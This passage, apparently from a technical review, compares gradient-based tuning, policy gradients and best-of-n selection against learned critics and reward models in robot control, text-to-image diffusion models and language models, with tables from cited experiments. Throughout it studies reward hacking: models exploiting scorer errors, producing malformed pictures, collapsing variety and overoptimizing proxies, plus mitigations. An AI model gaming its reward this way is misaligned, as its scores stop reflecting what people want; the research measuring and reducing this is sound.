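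1. Before the first reward, training on an almost empty signal pushed the actor to an extreme. In the failed runs, it always moved right by 0.1.
2. The critic learned the values of this policy. Actions that crossed zero immediately scored 1, and all others scored 0.
3. At the actor's choice, the critic was flat, so ∇ₐQ was zero and the actor did not change.
4. Since the actor did not change, neither did the critic's targets.

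In the idealized version of this deadlock, the critic predicts exactly what the current policy will earn, so overestimation is not the cause. The critic also gives the correct action the highest score. The actor cannot reach that action because its update uses only the critic's slope at the action it already takes. When Matheron and colleagues replaced the robot's behaviour with perfect behaviour after 20,000 steps, the stuck runs did not recover.

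They then changed the actor's update, sampling 100 actions at each state and training the actor toward the one with the highest score. The success rate quickly reached 100%. At position 0, half of all possible actions earn the reward, so 100 samples are practically certain to include one. Even at position 0.09, where only 5% of actions earn it, the chance is 99.4%.

Soft actor-critic, an algorithm with a random actor, also solved the task immediately. It still uses the critic's gradient, but takes it at actions spread around the actor's average, some of which can land where the critic slopes. The problem was therefore specific to taking the gradient at a single point. A real network also tends to smooth the step between 0 and 1 into a slope, and this inaccuracy gives the actor a gradient to follow. Matheron and colleagues say this is why the actor drifted right in half of all runs but got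 stuck in only 1%.

Success rates alone can't distinguish this failure from exploitation of the critic's errors. A direct test would be to freeze the critic and compare its score for the actor's action with its scores for sampled candidates. If some candidates score higher, the actor has failed to maximize the critic. If the actor's action scores highest but yields less reward than the candidates do, the actor is exploiting an error.

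Swerdlow and colleagues report success in their comparison, but not these scores. The rise and fall on puzzle-4x4 is consistent with the actor exploiting the critic's errors, although an unstable critic could produce the same curve. Tool Hang is harder to interpret. With a weak anchor, the actor may have followed the critic's errors, while with a very strong one it could do little more than copy a cloned policy that seldom succeeds.

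### What new data correct

With a fixed dataset, a critic can overrate an action indefinitely. If the robot can practise, the actor chooses the overrated action, the robot tries it, and the disappointing result enters the training data. Lin and colleagues think this is why training an actor against its critic makes much more sense with practice than without it.

The correction can take several attempts. Suppose the critic assigns an action a value of −10 when its true value is about −60. After the robot tries it, the new target is −1 + 0.99 · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the actor's next choice. If the critic's value for a′ is correct, at about −60, the target is −60.4 and most of the error disappears. If that value is also −10, the target is −10.9 and little changes until the robot has tried a′ as well. Practice also corrects overrated actions more readily than underrated ones, since the robot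 rarely chooses an action with a low score.

On four of the six tasks in the table (antmaze-large, cube-double, cube-triple and scene), FQL and selection with an ordinary critic were 17 to 39 points apart before practice and at most 7 apart afterward. This is consistent with practice correcting errors that the gradient had exploited. However, both methods ended at 90% or more on three of these tasks, which left little room for a gap. Cube-triple is the most informative of the four, because FQL rose from 4% to only 83%.

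Practice widened selection's lead on the other two tasks, from 20 to 67 points on humanoidmaze-medium and from 16 to 30 on puzzle-4x4. This raised selection's average lead over all six tasks from about 7 points to 16. The puzzle result depends heavily on luck. FQL's eight runs had a mean of 38% and a standard deviation of 52 points, which is consistent with three runs solving the puzzle and five failing completely. Two of selection's eight runs also collapsed.

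A million steps of practice should expose many of the actions the critic overrates, so exploitation of the critic's errors does not easily explain by itself why FQL remained at 22% on humanoidmaze-medium. The anchor may have kept the actor too close to a poor clone, or the actor may have failed to find high-scoring actions. Each method also collected its own data, so the better one had better attempts to learn from.

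RLPD, a different gradient method, did much better on the puzzle. It trains a random actor on the critic's gradient without an anchor and mixes recorded data with new data in every batch. After practice, it solved puzzle-4x4 in essentially every attempt, compared with 68% for selection. It also reached 99% or 100% on antmaze-large and scene, but stayed at 8% or below on the other three tasks.

### Using the gradient near recorded behaviour

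Several recent methods follow the critic's gradient but aim to give no probability to actions the clone never takes. Li and Levine's method trains a new flow model toward the clone's distribution multiplied by e^(τQ), which is the exponential tilting from the worked model, with τ setting its strength. The obvious way to use the gradient, differentiating through every step that turns noise into an action, can be unstable because a badly behaved derivative in one step multiplies with those in the others.

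Adjoint matching, the technique they adopt from image generation, avoids this:

1. Generate an action with the new flow, adding some noise along the way.
2. Compute the gradient of τQ at the finished action.
3. Carry that gradient back to each earlier step, using the derivatives of the fixed clone rather than those of the model in training.
4. Train the new flow's velocity at time t to exceed the clone's by (1 − t)/t times the carried-back gradient.

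Time runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished action, so the correction is large early and shrinks to zero at the end. Li and Levine prove that the exact optimum is the tilted distribution, and they report that the method consistently beats earlier ones on hard tasks with rare rewards, both offline and with practice.

Swerdlow and colleagues suggest that adjoint matching might narrow the gap they found between gradients and selection. They ran it in their practice experiments on RoboMimic, but the three methods they name as eventually solving Lift, Can and Square do not include it, and all three methods chose among candidates.

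A policy that stays within the clone's support is still exposed to the critic's errors there. With τ = 1, overrating an action by 5 multiplies its probability by e⁵, about 148, relative to an equally good action that the critic rates correctly. Best-of-8 can make an action at most eight times as likely in a single decision.

Two 2026 papers extend the approach. *QAMM* adapts it to flow models that produce an action in a few steps, and *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* applies it to policies that learn first from recorded data and then from practice.

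Zhou and colleagues leave the clone unchanged and use the gradient only when the robot acts. At each step from noise to action, their method, QGF, adds a multiple of the critic's gradient to the clone's velocity. Choosing where to compute that gradient is difficult because a half-finished action is still partly noise, and the critic was trained to score only finished ones.

They illustrate this with a one-dimensional example in which the score is the negative squared distance to the best action, so the critic has no errors to exploit. Taking the gradient at half-finished actions still led to the wrong action, whatever weight they gave it. QGF instead extrapolates from the half-finished action aₜ to an estimate of the finished one,

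â = aₜ + (1 − t) · v(s, aₜ, t),

where v is the clone's velocity, and uses ∇Q at â.

The clone and the critic are both fully trained before anyone decides how to combine them, so researchers can compare selection and gradients on the same frozen critic. Zhou and colleagues report that QGF outperforms earlier methods that improve a fixed policy at the moment of acting, among which they count best-of-n. They also found that the rough one-step estimate worked better than running the flow to the end. They attribute this to the estimate tying the action less closely to the recorded data, so a small departure from recorded behaviour seems to have helped.

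## Image generators: reward gradients, policy gradients and best-of-16

Developers can tune a text-to-image model with a scorer's gradient or a policy gradient, or they can leave it unchanged and pick the best of several pictures it generates. All three procedures can use the same scorer. The proxy score comes from a network trained on people's ratings, and the gold score is what people think of the pictures.

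Four scorers recur in these experiments. The LAION aesthetic predictor rates a picture from 1 to 10 based on the picture alone. HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward were trained on people's preferences among generated pictures, and their scores also depend on the prompt. HPSv2 and PickScore are fine-tuned versions of CLIP. Gradient ascent could raise this kind of network's score on images of pure noise.

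### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, it receives a picture x₀ mixed with random noise ε,

xₜ = αₜ · x₀ + σₜ · ε,

and learns to predict ε from xₜ, the prompt and the step number t. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and repeats two operations, typically 50 times. It uses its prediction ε̂ to estimate the finished picture,

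x̂₀ = (xₜ − σₜ · ε̂)/αₜ,

and then puts back slightly less noise than before:

xₜ₋₁ = αₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + σₜ₋₁ · ε̂.

The starting noise is the only random input to this sampler, called DDIM, so the picture is a fixed function of that noise, the prompt and the model's weights. Other samplers add fresh noise at every step. Stable Diffusion, the model family in most of these experiments, works on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then turns into pixels.

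### Passing the scorer's gradient back through the sampler

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) treats the whole sampler as the generator in the pathwise update. Its method, DRaFT, generates an image, scores it, and passes the scorer's gradient back through the decoder and all 50 denoising steps to the weights. To save memory, DRaFT freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices (LoRA), and it recomputes intermediate results during the backward pass instead of storing them.

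A chain this long can be unstable, as with the robot policies that turn noise into actions. If every step lengthened the gradient by 20%, fifty steps would lengthen it about 9,100 times. Clark and colleagues did find that gradients exploded as they passed through more steps, so they tried several shorter routes:

- DRaFT-K differentiates only the last K steps and treats everything before them as fixed. DRaFT-50 is the full method.
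- DRaFT-LV differentiates only the last step. It also adds a little fresh noise to the finished picture twice, removes it again, and sums the gradients. This trains about twice as fast as DRaFT-1 for about 10% more compute.
- ReFL, an earlier method by Xu and colleagues, stops at a random step near the end, estimates the finished picture in one jump, and differentiates the score of that estimate.

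They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 with each method and measured the average HPSv2 score on test prompts.

| Method | Average HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.2695 |
| DRaFT-50 | 0.3033 |
| DRaFT-30 | 0.3116 |
| DRaFT-10 | 0.3431 |
| DRaFT-5 | 0.3500 |
| DRaFT-1 | 0.3467 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.3536 |
| ReFL | 0.3427 |

The most accurate gradient gave the smallest improvement. The gradient through one step is nearly at right angles to the gradient through more than 30 steps, so it is not even a rough approximation of the full gradient. Training through one step still changes the whole picture because the model uses the same added weights at every step. When Clark and colleagues switched those weights on for only the last few steps, the pictures changed little, and substantial changes took 10 to 20 steps.

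Even when the scorer's gradient is available, the sampler can make it hard to use. A reward-gradient method may get a low proxy score because of exploding gradients, in which case the score is not evidence of how accurate the scorer is.

Clark and colleagues also tried the approach that robot controllers use, training a critic to predict the final score from each intermediate step and following the critic's gradient. This beat DRaFT-50 but not the shortened versions, partly because the critic predicted poorly while the picture was still mostly noise.

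### DDPO: the same training from scores alone

DDPO, which Black and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats each denoising step as an action and applies a policy gradient. It needs a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step. Suppose the model proposes a mean mₜ and the sampler adds noise of size sₜ, so that xₜ₋₁ = mₜ + sₜ · zₜ, where zₜ is standard normal. The update is then

θ ← θ + η · (r − b) · Σₜ (∂mₜ/∂θ)ᵀ · zₜ/sₜ,

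where b is an average score. If a picture scores above average, the model shifts each step toward the noise that happened to occur there. If the picture scores below average, the model shifts away from it. DDPO also normalizes the scores and clips large updates, as PPO does.

The scorer's gradient includes a derivative for each of the 786,432 colour values in a 512 × 512 picture. DDPO uses only the reward r, so it has to determine by trial and error which parts of the noise mattered.

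Clark and colleagues compared the methods on the LAION aesthetic score, using 45 prompts that each named a common animal. DDPO reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 queries to the scorer. DDPO's developers supplied this result because their published one came from code with a bug. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT maximizes the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. With a 200-fold speedup, DRaFT would need about 250 queries to match DDPO's score.

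The advantage can be much smaller by other measures. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) trained Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with 1.5 million prompts. On the same hardware, DRaFT took 8.4 hours to reach its plateau, and a policy gradient similar to DDPO took 12.1 hours to reach its own. Clark and colleagues instead measured how quickly the score rose.

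Neither speed comparison measures how good the pictures are at a given score. After the same number of queries, DRaFT may show more reward hacking simply because it has raised the score more.

### Best-of-16 and optimizing the starting noise

The HPSv2 comparison included two procedures that don't change the model's weights. Best-of-16 used images from untuned Stable Diffusion 1.4. DOODL, a method by Wallace and colleagues, used the scorer's gradient to adjust the starting noise over 20 steps. It rescaled the noise after each step to keep it from growing larger than the model would normally receive.

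DRaFT-LV scored highest. Clark and colleagues plotted the scores of best-of-16 and DOODL without printing the numbers, but a simple calculation helps explain why best-of-16 scored lower. DRaFT-LV raised the average score by 0.084. If scores for one prompt are normally distributed, best-of-16 raises their average by 1.77 standard deviations, so it could match DRaFT-LV only if the standard deviation were 0.048. For comparison, the average scores of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the newer SDXL Base 0.9 differ by 0.008.

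DOODL's result suggests that access to the scorer's gradient is not enough for the highest scores. Its search was limited to pictures that the fixed model makes from ordinary noise, while DRaFT changed the model over 10,000 updates. DOODL also took only 20 steps per picture, so a longer search might have scored higher.

Best-of-16 and DOODL need extra compute for every request, while DRaFT needs it during training. Best-of-16 takes sixteen times as long as making one picture, and DOODL takes about sixty times as long. A DRaFT model runs at normal speed, but its training produced 160,000 pictures. Best-of-16 makes fifteen extra pictures per request, so it would pass that total after about 10,700 requests, ignoring the compute for DRaFT's backward passes.

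A higher proxy score alone does not show that a procedure exploits the scorer more. In the linear worked model, half of every gain was real no matter how far the procedure went. Some of DRaFT's gains were also clearly real. After training on a mixture of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score, the model almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the untuned model did so less than half the time.

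Another test in the paper separates real gains from exploitation a little better. When DRaFT-LV trained on PickScore instead of HPSv2, the HPSv2 score rose by 0.0175, about a fifth of the rise from training on HPSv2 directly. The rest of the direct gain may come from exploiting HPSv2's errors, or from preferences that HPSv2 captures and PickScore misses. Some of the fifth that carried over may also be exploitation, since both scorers started from the same CLIP model and probably share some errors.

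### How the pictures went wrong

During aesthetic training, the pictures improved at first and later became nearly identical. HPSv2 training made pictures more colourful and less like photographs. The model trained on the mixture of scorers sometimes drew elaborate detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

Clark and colleagues also rewarded the generator for pictures that survive JPEG compression badly, which a formula measures exactly. Too much training on this reward produced harsh textures and an octopus with more than eight arms. The reward has no learned errors that following its gradient could exploit, so the damage came from a poor choice of goal.

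In another experiment, the model learned to turn prompts such as "mouse" into pictures that an ImageNet classifier labeled "cat". The animals kept roughly their own shapes but acquired cat-like textures. Pixel-level attacks on classifiers can succeed with changes that nobody notices, but here the gradient had to act through an image generator, and the changes were easy to see.

In an appendix, Clark and colleagues compare three ways of limiting the damage from training on HPSv2, with PickScore as the check: stopping early, penalizing KL divergence from the original model, and multiplying the added LoRA weights by a constant below 1 after training. Shrinking the weights worked best and needs only one training run. They shrank the mixed-reward model's LoRA weights to 75% of their trained size before making the sample pictures in the paper.

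Restoring variety was harder. Randomly disabling up to 95% of the aesthetic scorer's units during training did not stop the pictures from becoming alike. A bonus for differences between the pictures in a batch increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score, and some pictures became overly stylized.

### Does access to the gradient make hacking worse?

According to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026), Zhang and colleagues hypothesized that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they have direct access to the reward's gradients. Zhang and colleagues offered their policy-gradient method as a more robust alternative.

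*Explore or Converge?* (2026) blames reward hacking on "indiscriminate reward backpropagation", objecting that a single final reward guides every denoising step in the same way. This objection is not specific to following a scorer's gradient, because it also applies to DDPO, which never differentiates the scorer.

Zhang and colleagues used five methods to train models on ImageReward until the scores levelled off, except with RAFT, which diverged. Human raters then compared pictures from the policy-gradient model with pictures from each of the others on 400 prompts. Both pictures in a pair used the same random seed, and five raters judged each pair. The table gives average scores on prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts.

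| Method | Uses the scorer's gradient | ImageReward (optimized) | Aesthetic score (not optimized) | Rank with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | – | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |
| Policy gradient | no | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted training | no | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| DRaFT | yes | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| ReFL | yes | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| RAFT | no | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |

The policy gradient and DRaFT ended with nearly the same proxy score, yet people preferred the policy gradient's pictures. This comes close to the test the question calls for, matching methods on proxy score and then asking human judges. DRaFT was also the only method whose aesthetic score fell below the untuned model's. Zhang and colleagues found excessive detail and fine-grained noise in pictures from both DRaFT and ReFL.

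The comparison has weaknesses, however. The scores only happened to match, and only on one set of prompts. On another, PartiPrompts, the policy gradient scored 0.731 and DRaFT 0.632. The policy-gradient objective also included the model's ordinary denoising loss on real picture–text pairs, which Zhang and colleagues added to prevent overoptimization. That term, rather than the choice of gradient, could explain the better pictures.

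ReFL's fourth place is weak evidence about gradients, because its proxy score was far higher than the others'. It might have ranked higher if it had been stopped at 0.845. RAFT, which uses only scores, came last. It repeatedly trains the model on the highest-scoring pictures from the model's latest version, much like the repeated best-of-n in the worked model. Zhang and colleagues attribute its failure to the shrinking variety of those pictures. RAFT also had the second-highest aesthetic score, which is a reason not to rely on another scorer in place of people.

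A cleaner test would need few resources. Experimenters could train one model with each method, using the same extra terms, then scale down the LoRA weights until the models' average ImageReward scores match, and ask raters to compare the pictures. Some of the material may already exist. *PRDP* (Deng, 2024) tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 using scores alone, with the same weighted mixture of PickScore, HPSv2 and aesthetic score that Clark and colleagues used for their large model, although the training prompts were different.

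### Artefacts from score-only training

Hong and colleagues' experiments show that reward hacking can occur without the scorer's gradient. They used reinforcement learning to train Janus-Pro, which generates a picture as a sequence of discrete tokens, on HPS (a human-preference scorer), on GDino (an object detector), on ORM (a language model fine-tuned to check pictures against prompts), and on HPS and GDino together. Each reward mainly improved the measures most similar to it. With HPS alone, the measured scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 training steps.

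Models trained on each reward also produced malformed pictures, with bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, one with artefacts and one without, and checked which picture each scorer preferred, counting a tie as half right. They also had GPT-4o judge the realism of the trained models' pictures.

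| Reward in training | Accuracy on the pairs | Realism, 1-billion-parameter model | Realism, 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.355 | 0.547 |
| HPS | 53% | 0.452 | 0.475 |
| GDino | 58% | 0.410 | 0.517 |
| ORM | 56% | 0.475 | 0.580 |
| HPS and GDino | – | 0.481 | 0.570 |

HPS did little better than chance. The detector and ORM gave both pictures the same score in about 70% of the pairs. These errors are in the scores themselves, not just in their gradient. Best-of-16 with HPS would presumably pick malformed pictures about as often as the model makes them. A policy gradient can make them more common if they tend to occur with something that HPS rewards.

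Adding a scorer that detects artefacts raised the realism of the HPS-trained 7-billion-parameter model from 0.475 to 0.661. The optimizer still used only the scores, not their gradients, so the earlier lack of a penalty for artefacts explains much of the low realism.

On average, though, score-only training raised GPT-4o's realism ratings for the smaller model with all four rewards, and lowered them for the larger model only with HPS and GDino. Hong and colleagues showed that score-only training isn't safe, but they did not train any model with the scorer's gradient, so their results don't show whether reward gradients are worse.

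### Smoothing the scorer before differentiating it

If the gradient adds a danger of its own, it should come from places where the score rises steeply over tiny changes to the picture. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, measure this sharpness by moving a picture a short distance ρ in the direction that lowers its score fastest:

sharpness = r(x) − r(x − ρ · ∇r/|∇r|).

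For small ρ, sharpness is roughly ρ times the length of the gradient. When Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on HPSv2 with DRaFT, sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, neither of which the training optimized. Sharpness and both scores change as training proceeds, so the correlations alone do not show that sharpness lowered the scores.

The remedy replaces a picture's score with the lowest score within distance ρ of it. A narrow peak then loses most of its value because low-scoring pictures lie close by. In practice, the method generates a picture, moves it a distance ρ in the direction that lowers the score, and differentiates the score at the new point. Before computing the update, it also shifts the diffusion model's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the score.

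They added this smoothing to four reward-gradient methods. AlignProp differentiates through a random number of final steps, and DRTune through only about a tenth of the steps, spread over the whole process. Each arrow in the table goes from the result of ordinary training to the result of smoothed training. The optimized score is measured with HPSv2 version 2.1 and is on a different scale from Clark and colleagues' results. Some entries differ between the paper's tables, and the smoothed ImageReward figures for ReFL and DRTune come from its ablation study.

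| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore (held out) | ImageReward (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.126 → 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 | 0.032 → 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.794 → 0.932 |
| DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 | 0.842 → 0.903 |

Smoothing improved both held-out scores for every method, and it also raised the score being optimized. The held-out gains therefore did not come simply from optimizing less, and part of them may come from more effective training rather than reduced exploitation.

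Dividing the held-out gain by the HPSv2.1 gain helps to separate the two. For DRaFT-LV, PickScore rose by 0.036 per point of HPSv2.1 without smoothing and by 0.076 with it. For ReFL the ratio barely changed, from 0.124 to 0.129, and for DRTune it fell from 0.120 to 0.114. AlignProp had the largest improvement, but it often differentiates long chains of steps, so smoothing may mainly have kept its gradients from exploding. DRaFT-LV shows the clearest sign of reduced exploitation, while the two methods with the highest scores show little sign of it.

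Kim and Sim set ρ to 0.01, which in their formula is the length of the whole change to the picture. Spread over 786,432 colour values, that is about 0.00001 each, hundreds of times less than one grey level. Either the scorer's gradient changes over extremely short distances, or much of the benefit has another source. Shifting only the weights worked about as well as shifting only the picture.

An experiment in Clark and colleagues' appendix supports the idea that the gradient changes quickly. DRaFT-LV adds noise to copies of a picture, removes it, and computes the scorer's gradient separately for each copy. To save compute, they tried using the original picture's gradient for every copy, but training became unstable. They thought this might be because the gradients at the original and at the copies differed too much.

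If smoothing reduces hacking, then part of the harm from reward gradients comes from local sharpness. This sharpness should affect score-only methods less, because a policy gradient averages over the model's varied outputs and best-of-16 compares sixteen quite different pictures. Kim and Sim left score-only training for future work. They also asked 17 people to compare pictures, but describe that study as too small to be conclusive.

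### Why variety disappears under any method

The near-identical pictures from DRaFT may look like the work of a gradient that has found a flaw, but a simpler explanation applies to every training method. For a given prompt, the average score is

Σ p(x) · r(x),

where p(x) is the chance of making picture x. Shifting probability from any picture to a higher-scoring one always raises this sum. The maximum is reached when the model makes only the top-scoring picture, or only pictures that tie for the top. The argument does not depend on how the optimizer computes its updates.

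Loss of variety doesn't depend on errors in the scorer either. If people on average liked one picture of a fox slightly more than all others, a model trained against a perfect scorer would also draw only that fox. Loss of variety is therefore weak evidence that a model is exploiting the scorer's errors. This may also explain why disabling parts of the aesthetic scorer did not help, since the average of many damaged scorers still has a top-scoring picture.

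With a KL penalty, the optimum is the exponentially tilted distribution, which keeps some variety unless β is small. Suppose the original model makes two pictures equally often and one scores one point higher. The tuned model makes the higher-scoring picture 2.7 times as often as the other with β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often with β = 0.1. Best-of-16 can't concentrate its output as much, because it makes no picture more than 16 times as likely as it was under the original model.

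*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model trained with DDPO, which uses no reward gradient, can lose variety. The experiment trained a small diffusion model on data with several clusters, using a reward that was high in more than one cluster. With a strong KL penalty the reward did not rise, and with a weak one the model collapsed severely onto part of the high-reward region.

A KL penalty may only delay reward hacking. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) compared training runs with and without the penalty at similar rewards and found similar kinds of reward hacking in both. With human-preference rewards, the model fell back on a few styles and colours. With rewards that a program can verify, the damage was usually worse and included missing backgrounds.

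### GARDO, a remedy for score-only training

He and colleagues start from a failure of Flow-GRPO, which applies GRPO to models closely related to diffusion models. When it trained on a reward for legible text, it produced noisy, unrealistic pictures with blurred backgrounds. A KL penalty on every picture would restrain this, but it would also hold back pictures whose high scores are deserved. GARDO makes three changes:

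1. It applies the KL penalty only to the pictures with the most suspicious scores, about 10% of each batch. For each picture, GARDO computes the share of the batch that it beats on the optimized reward and subtracts the average share that it beats on the aesthetic score and ImageReward. A picture that beats 95% of the batch on legible text, but only 30% and 40% on the other two, gets a suspicion score of 0.60.
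2. It periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training, so that the penalty does not hold the model to its original level of quality.
3. It gives extra credit to pictures that are both good and unlike the others in the batch.

He et al. report less reward hacking and more variety across several rewards and held-out measures, with no slowdown in learning. In the small example with clusters, the full method found every high-reward cluster, including the one the original model produced least often.

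The suspicion score works only if the two other scorers are right where the optimized one is wrong. On Hong and colleagues' pairs, the aesthetic score ranked the well-formed picture higher only 42% of the time, and ImageReward did so 68% of the time. If all three scorers overrate a malformed picture, GARDO will not flag it. Replacing the reference model also removes the fixed limit on how far the model can drift, much as repeated rounds of best-of-n do.

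*Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (2025) anchors training to data instead of to an earlier model, by applying the ordinary denoising loss to real or synthetic pictures during reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues had added a similar loss to their policy gradient. This loss doesn't depend on how the reward enters the update, so developers could in principle add it to DRaFT too.

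## Language reward models: reinforcement learning against best-of-n

Because text consists of discrete tokens, developers usually optimize language models with a policy gradient or best-of-n. Neither method uses the scorer's gradient, so comparing them can show how much exploitation of the scorer varies even without that gradient.

### The 2022 experiment

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic comparison, using GPT-3 models. Their main policy had 1.2 billion parameters and had already learned from human-written examples to follow instructions. The 6-billion-parameter gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers trained the proxies on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest as a test set. They then optimized against each proxy with best-of-n and with PPO. The main PPO runs had no KL penalty, so only PPO's limit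 on the size of each update slowed the policy's drift from its starting point.

The riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" illustrates the scores for a single question in the experiment. The proxy had 12 million parameters.

| Samples | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
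| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score can only rise with more samples, while the gold score can rise or fall and follows a smooth curve only when averaged over many questions. The gold model also scores the pothole above the sponge, the riddle's usual answer, so it is an imperfect substitute for a person's judgment.

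### Two curves and their peaks

Let d = √KL, and measure the gold score from its average before optimization. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the average gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

They chose the formulas by trial and error and fitted α and β separately for each method. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it.

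For best-of-n, the derivative of the gold score is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β log d − β, so the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β · e^(α/β − 1).

Suppose, for illustration, that α = 0.5 and β = 0.1 for best-of-n, and α = 0.3 and β = 0.1 for reinforcement learning. The gold score for best-of-n then peaks at 0.625, when d = 2.5 (a KL divergence of 6.25 nats). The gold score for reinforcement learning peaks at about 0.739, when d = e² (a KL divergence of about 54.6 nats).

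| KL in nats | Gold score, best-of-n | Samples best-of-n needs | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 6 | 0.30 |
| 6.25 | 0.63 | 1,400 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 60,000 | 0.58 |
| 25 | 0 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 0.70 |
| 54.6 | −1.77 | 10²⁴ | 0.74 |
| 403 | −30 | 10¹⁷⁵ | 0 |

The last three entries for best-of-n only extend the formula, since nobody could draw that many samples.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 samples. They then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. Sixty times as many samples raised d by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16, so the extrapolation was shorter than the sample counts suggest.

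The formula for reinforcement learning is less well supported. The researchers also checked how well it extrapolated from low to high KL, but they had chosen it after seeing data from the full range. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right near that point. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixed the slope but made the extrapolation substantially worse.

The peak for reinforcement learning is also sensitive to the coefficients. Lowering β by 10% in the example moves that peak from 54.6 to 106 nats, but moves the best-of-n peak only from 6.25 to 7.7. A small error in the fit can therefore make the predicted stopping point for reinforcement learning far off.

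Larger proxies had a lower β under both methods, so their errors did less damage at a given distance. Using a larger policy did not increase the damage. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than the smaller one and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The researchers tried only these two policy sizes.

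The reinforcement-learning formula also gives a rough estimate of how much fresh labels could raise the gold score. Suppose developers divide the distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model on new comparisons before each stage. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by βd log k. In the example, four stages would raise the gold score at d = e² from 0.74 to 1.76. Gao and colleagues derived this gain but did not test it, and they expected the formula to fail when the stages become very short.

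### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Reinforcement learning gains less gold score per nat of KL than best-of-n early on, but it also takes more nats to overoptimize. Which method looks safer therefore depends on the KL at which they are compared. In the example, best-of-n is ahead at 1 nat, but by 25 nats the formula predicts that it has lost its entire gain, while reinforcement learning is still improving.

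Gao and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar gold scores at equal proxy score, and differed much more at equal KL. Most of the difference at equal KL therefore comes from how many nats each method uses to raise the proxy score by a given amount.

At equal proxy scores, reinforcement learning initially has a lower gold score than best-of-n, so it needs a bigger proxy gain to reach the same gold score. Later the difference reverses, and reinforcement learning's gold score peaks higher. PPO can reach good answers that the original model practically never gives, which may explain the higher peak, though the experiment didn't test this.

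The second comparison matters most to a developer who can see only the proxy score, because benefiting from the higher peak requires measuring the gold score well enough to stop optimizing there.

Gao and colleagues advise against comparing methods at equal KL, partly because some changes to a policy add KL without affecting either score. In the worked model, only two of the 1,000 dimensions affect quality or error. If training drifts by 0.1 in each of the other 998, it adds 998 × 0.1²/2, or about 5 nats, of KL and changes neither score. Best-of-n adds no KL in those dimensions.

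KL also grows differently in the two methods. In best-of-n, it grows with the logarithm of the number of samples. PPO builds each update on the previous one, and without a KL penalty its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Steady movement in one direction would also produce quadratic growth in the worked model, where a shift of length ℓ gives a KL of ℓ²/2 nats.

Adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy score at a given KL but not the gold score, so the gap between them widened. The penalty affected the gold score much as stopping training early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

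PPO did not differentiate the reward model in any of these experiments, so they provide no evidence about whether following a scorer's gradient leads to worse errors than using only its scores.

### Ensembles of reward models

If separately trained reward models make different errors, it should be harder for an optimizer to exploit several of them at once. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) tested this with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They repeated the 2022 setup with open models, using a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion, and a gold model with 7 billion. In some experiments they also flipped 25% of the labels, because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

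Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data with different random seeds. The researchers combined the scores in three ways, using the average, the lowest score, or the average minus λ times the variance. Suppose four proxies give a bad answer 0 and the fifth gives it 5, while all five give a sound answer 0.8. The bad answer's average is 1, so averaging ranks it above the sound answer. The sound answer still scores 0.8 under the other two methods, but the bad answer scores 0 when the lowest score is used and −1 when its variance of 4 is penalized with λ = 0.5.

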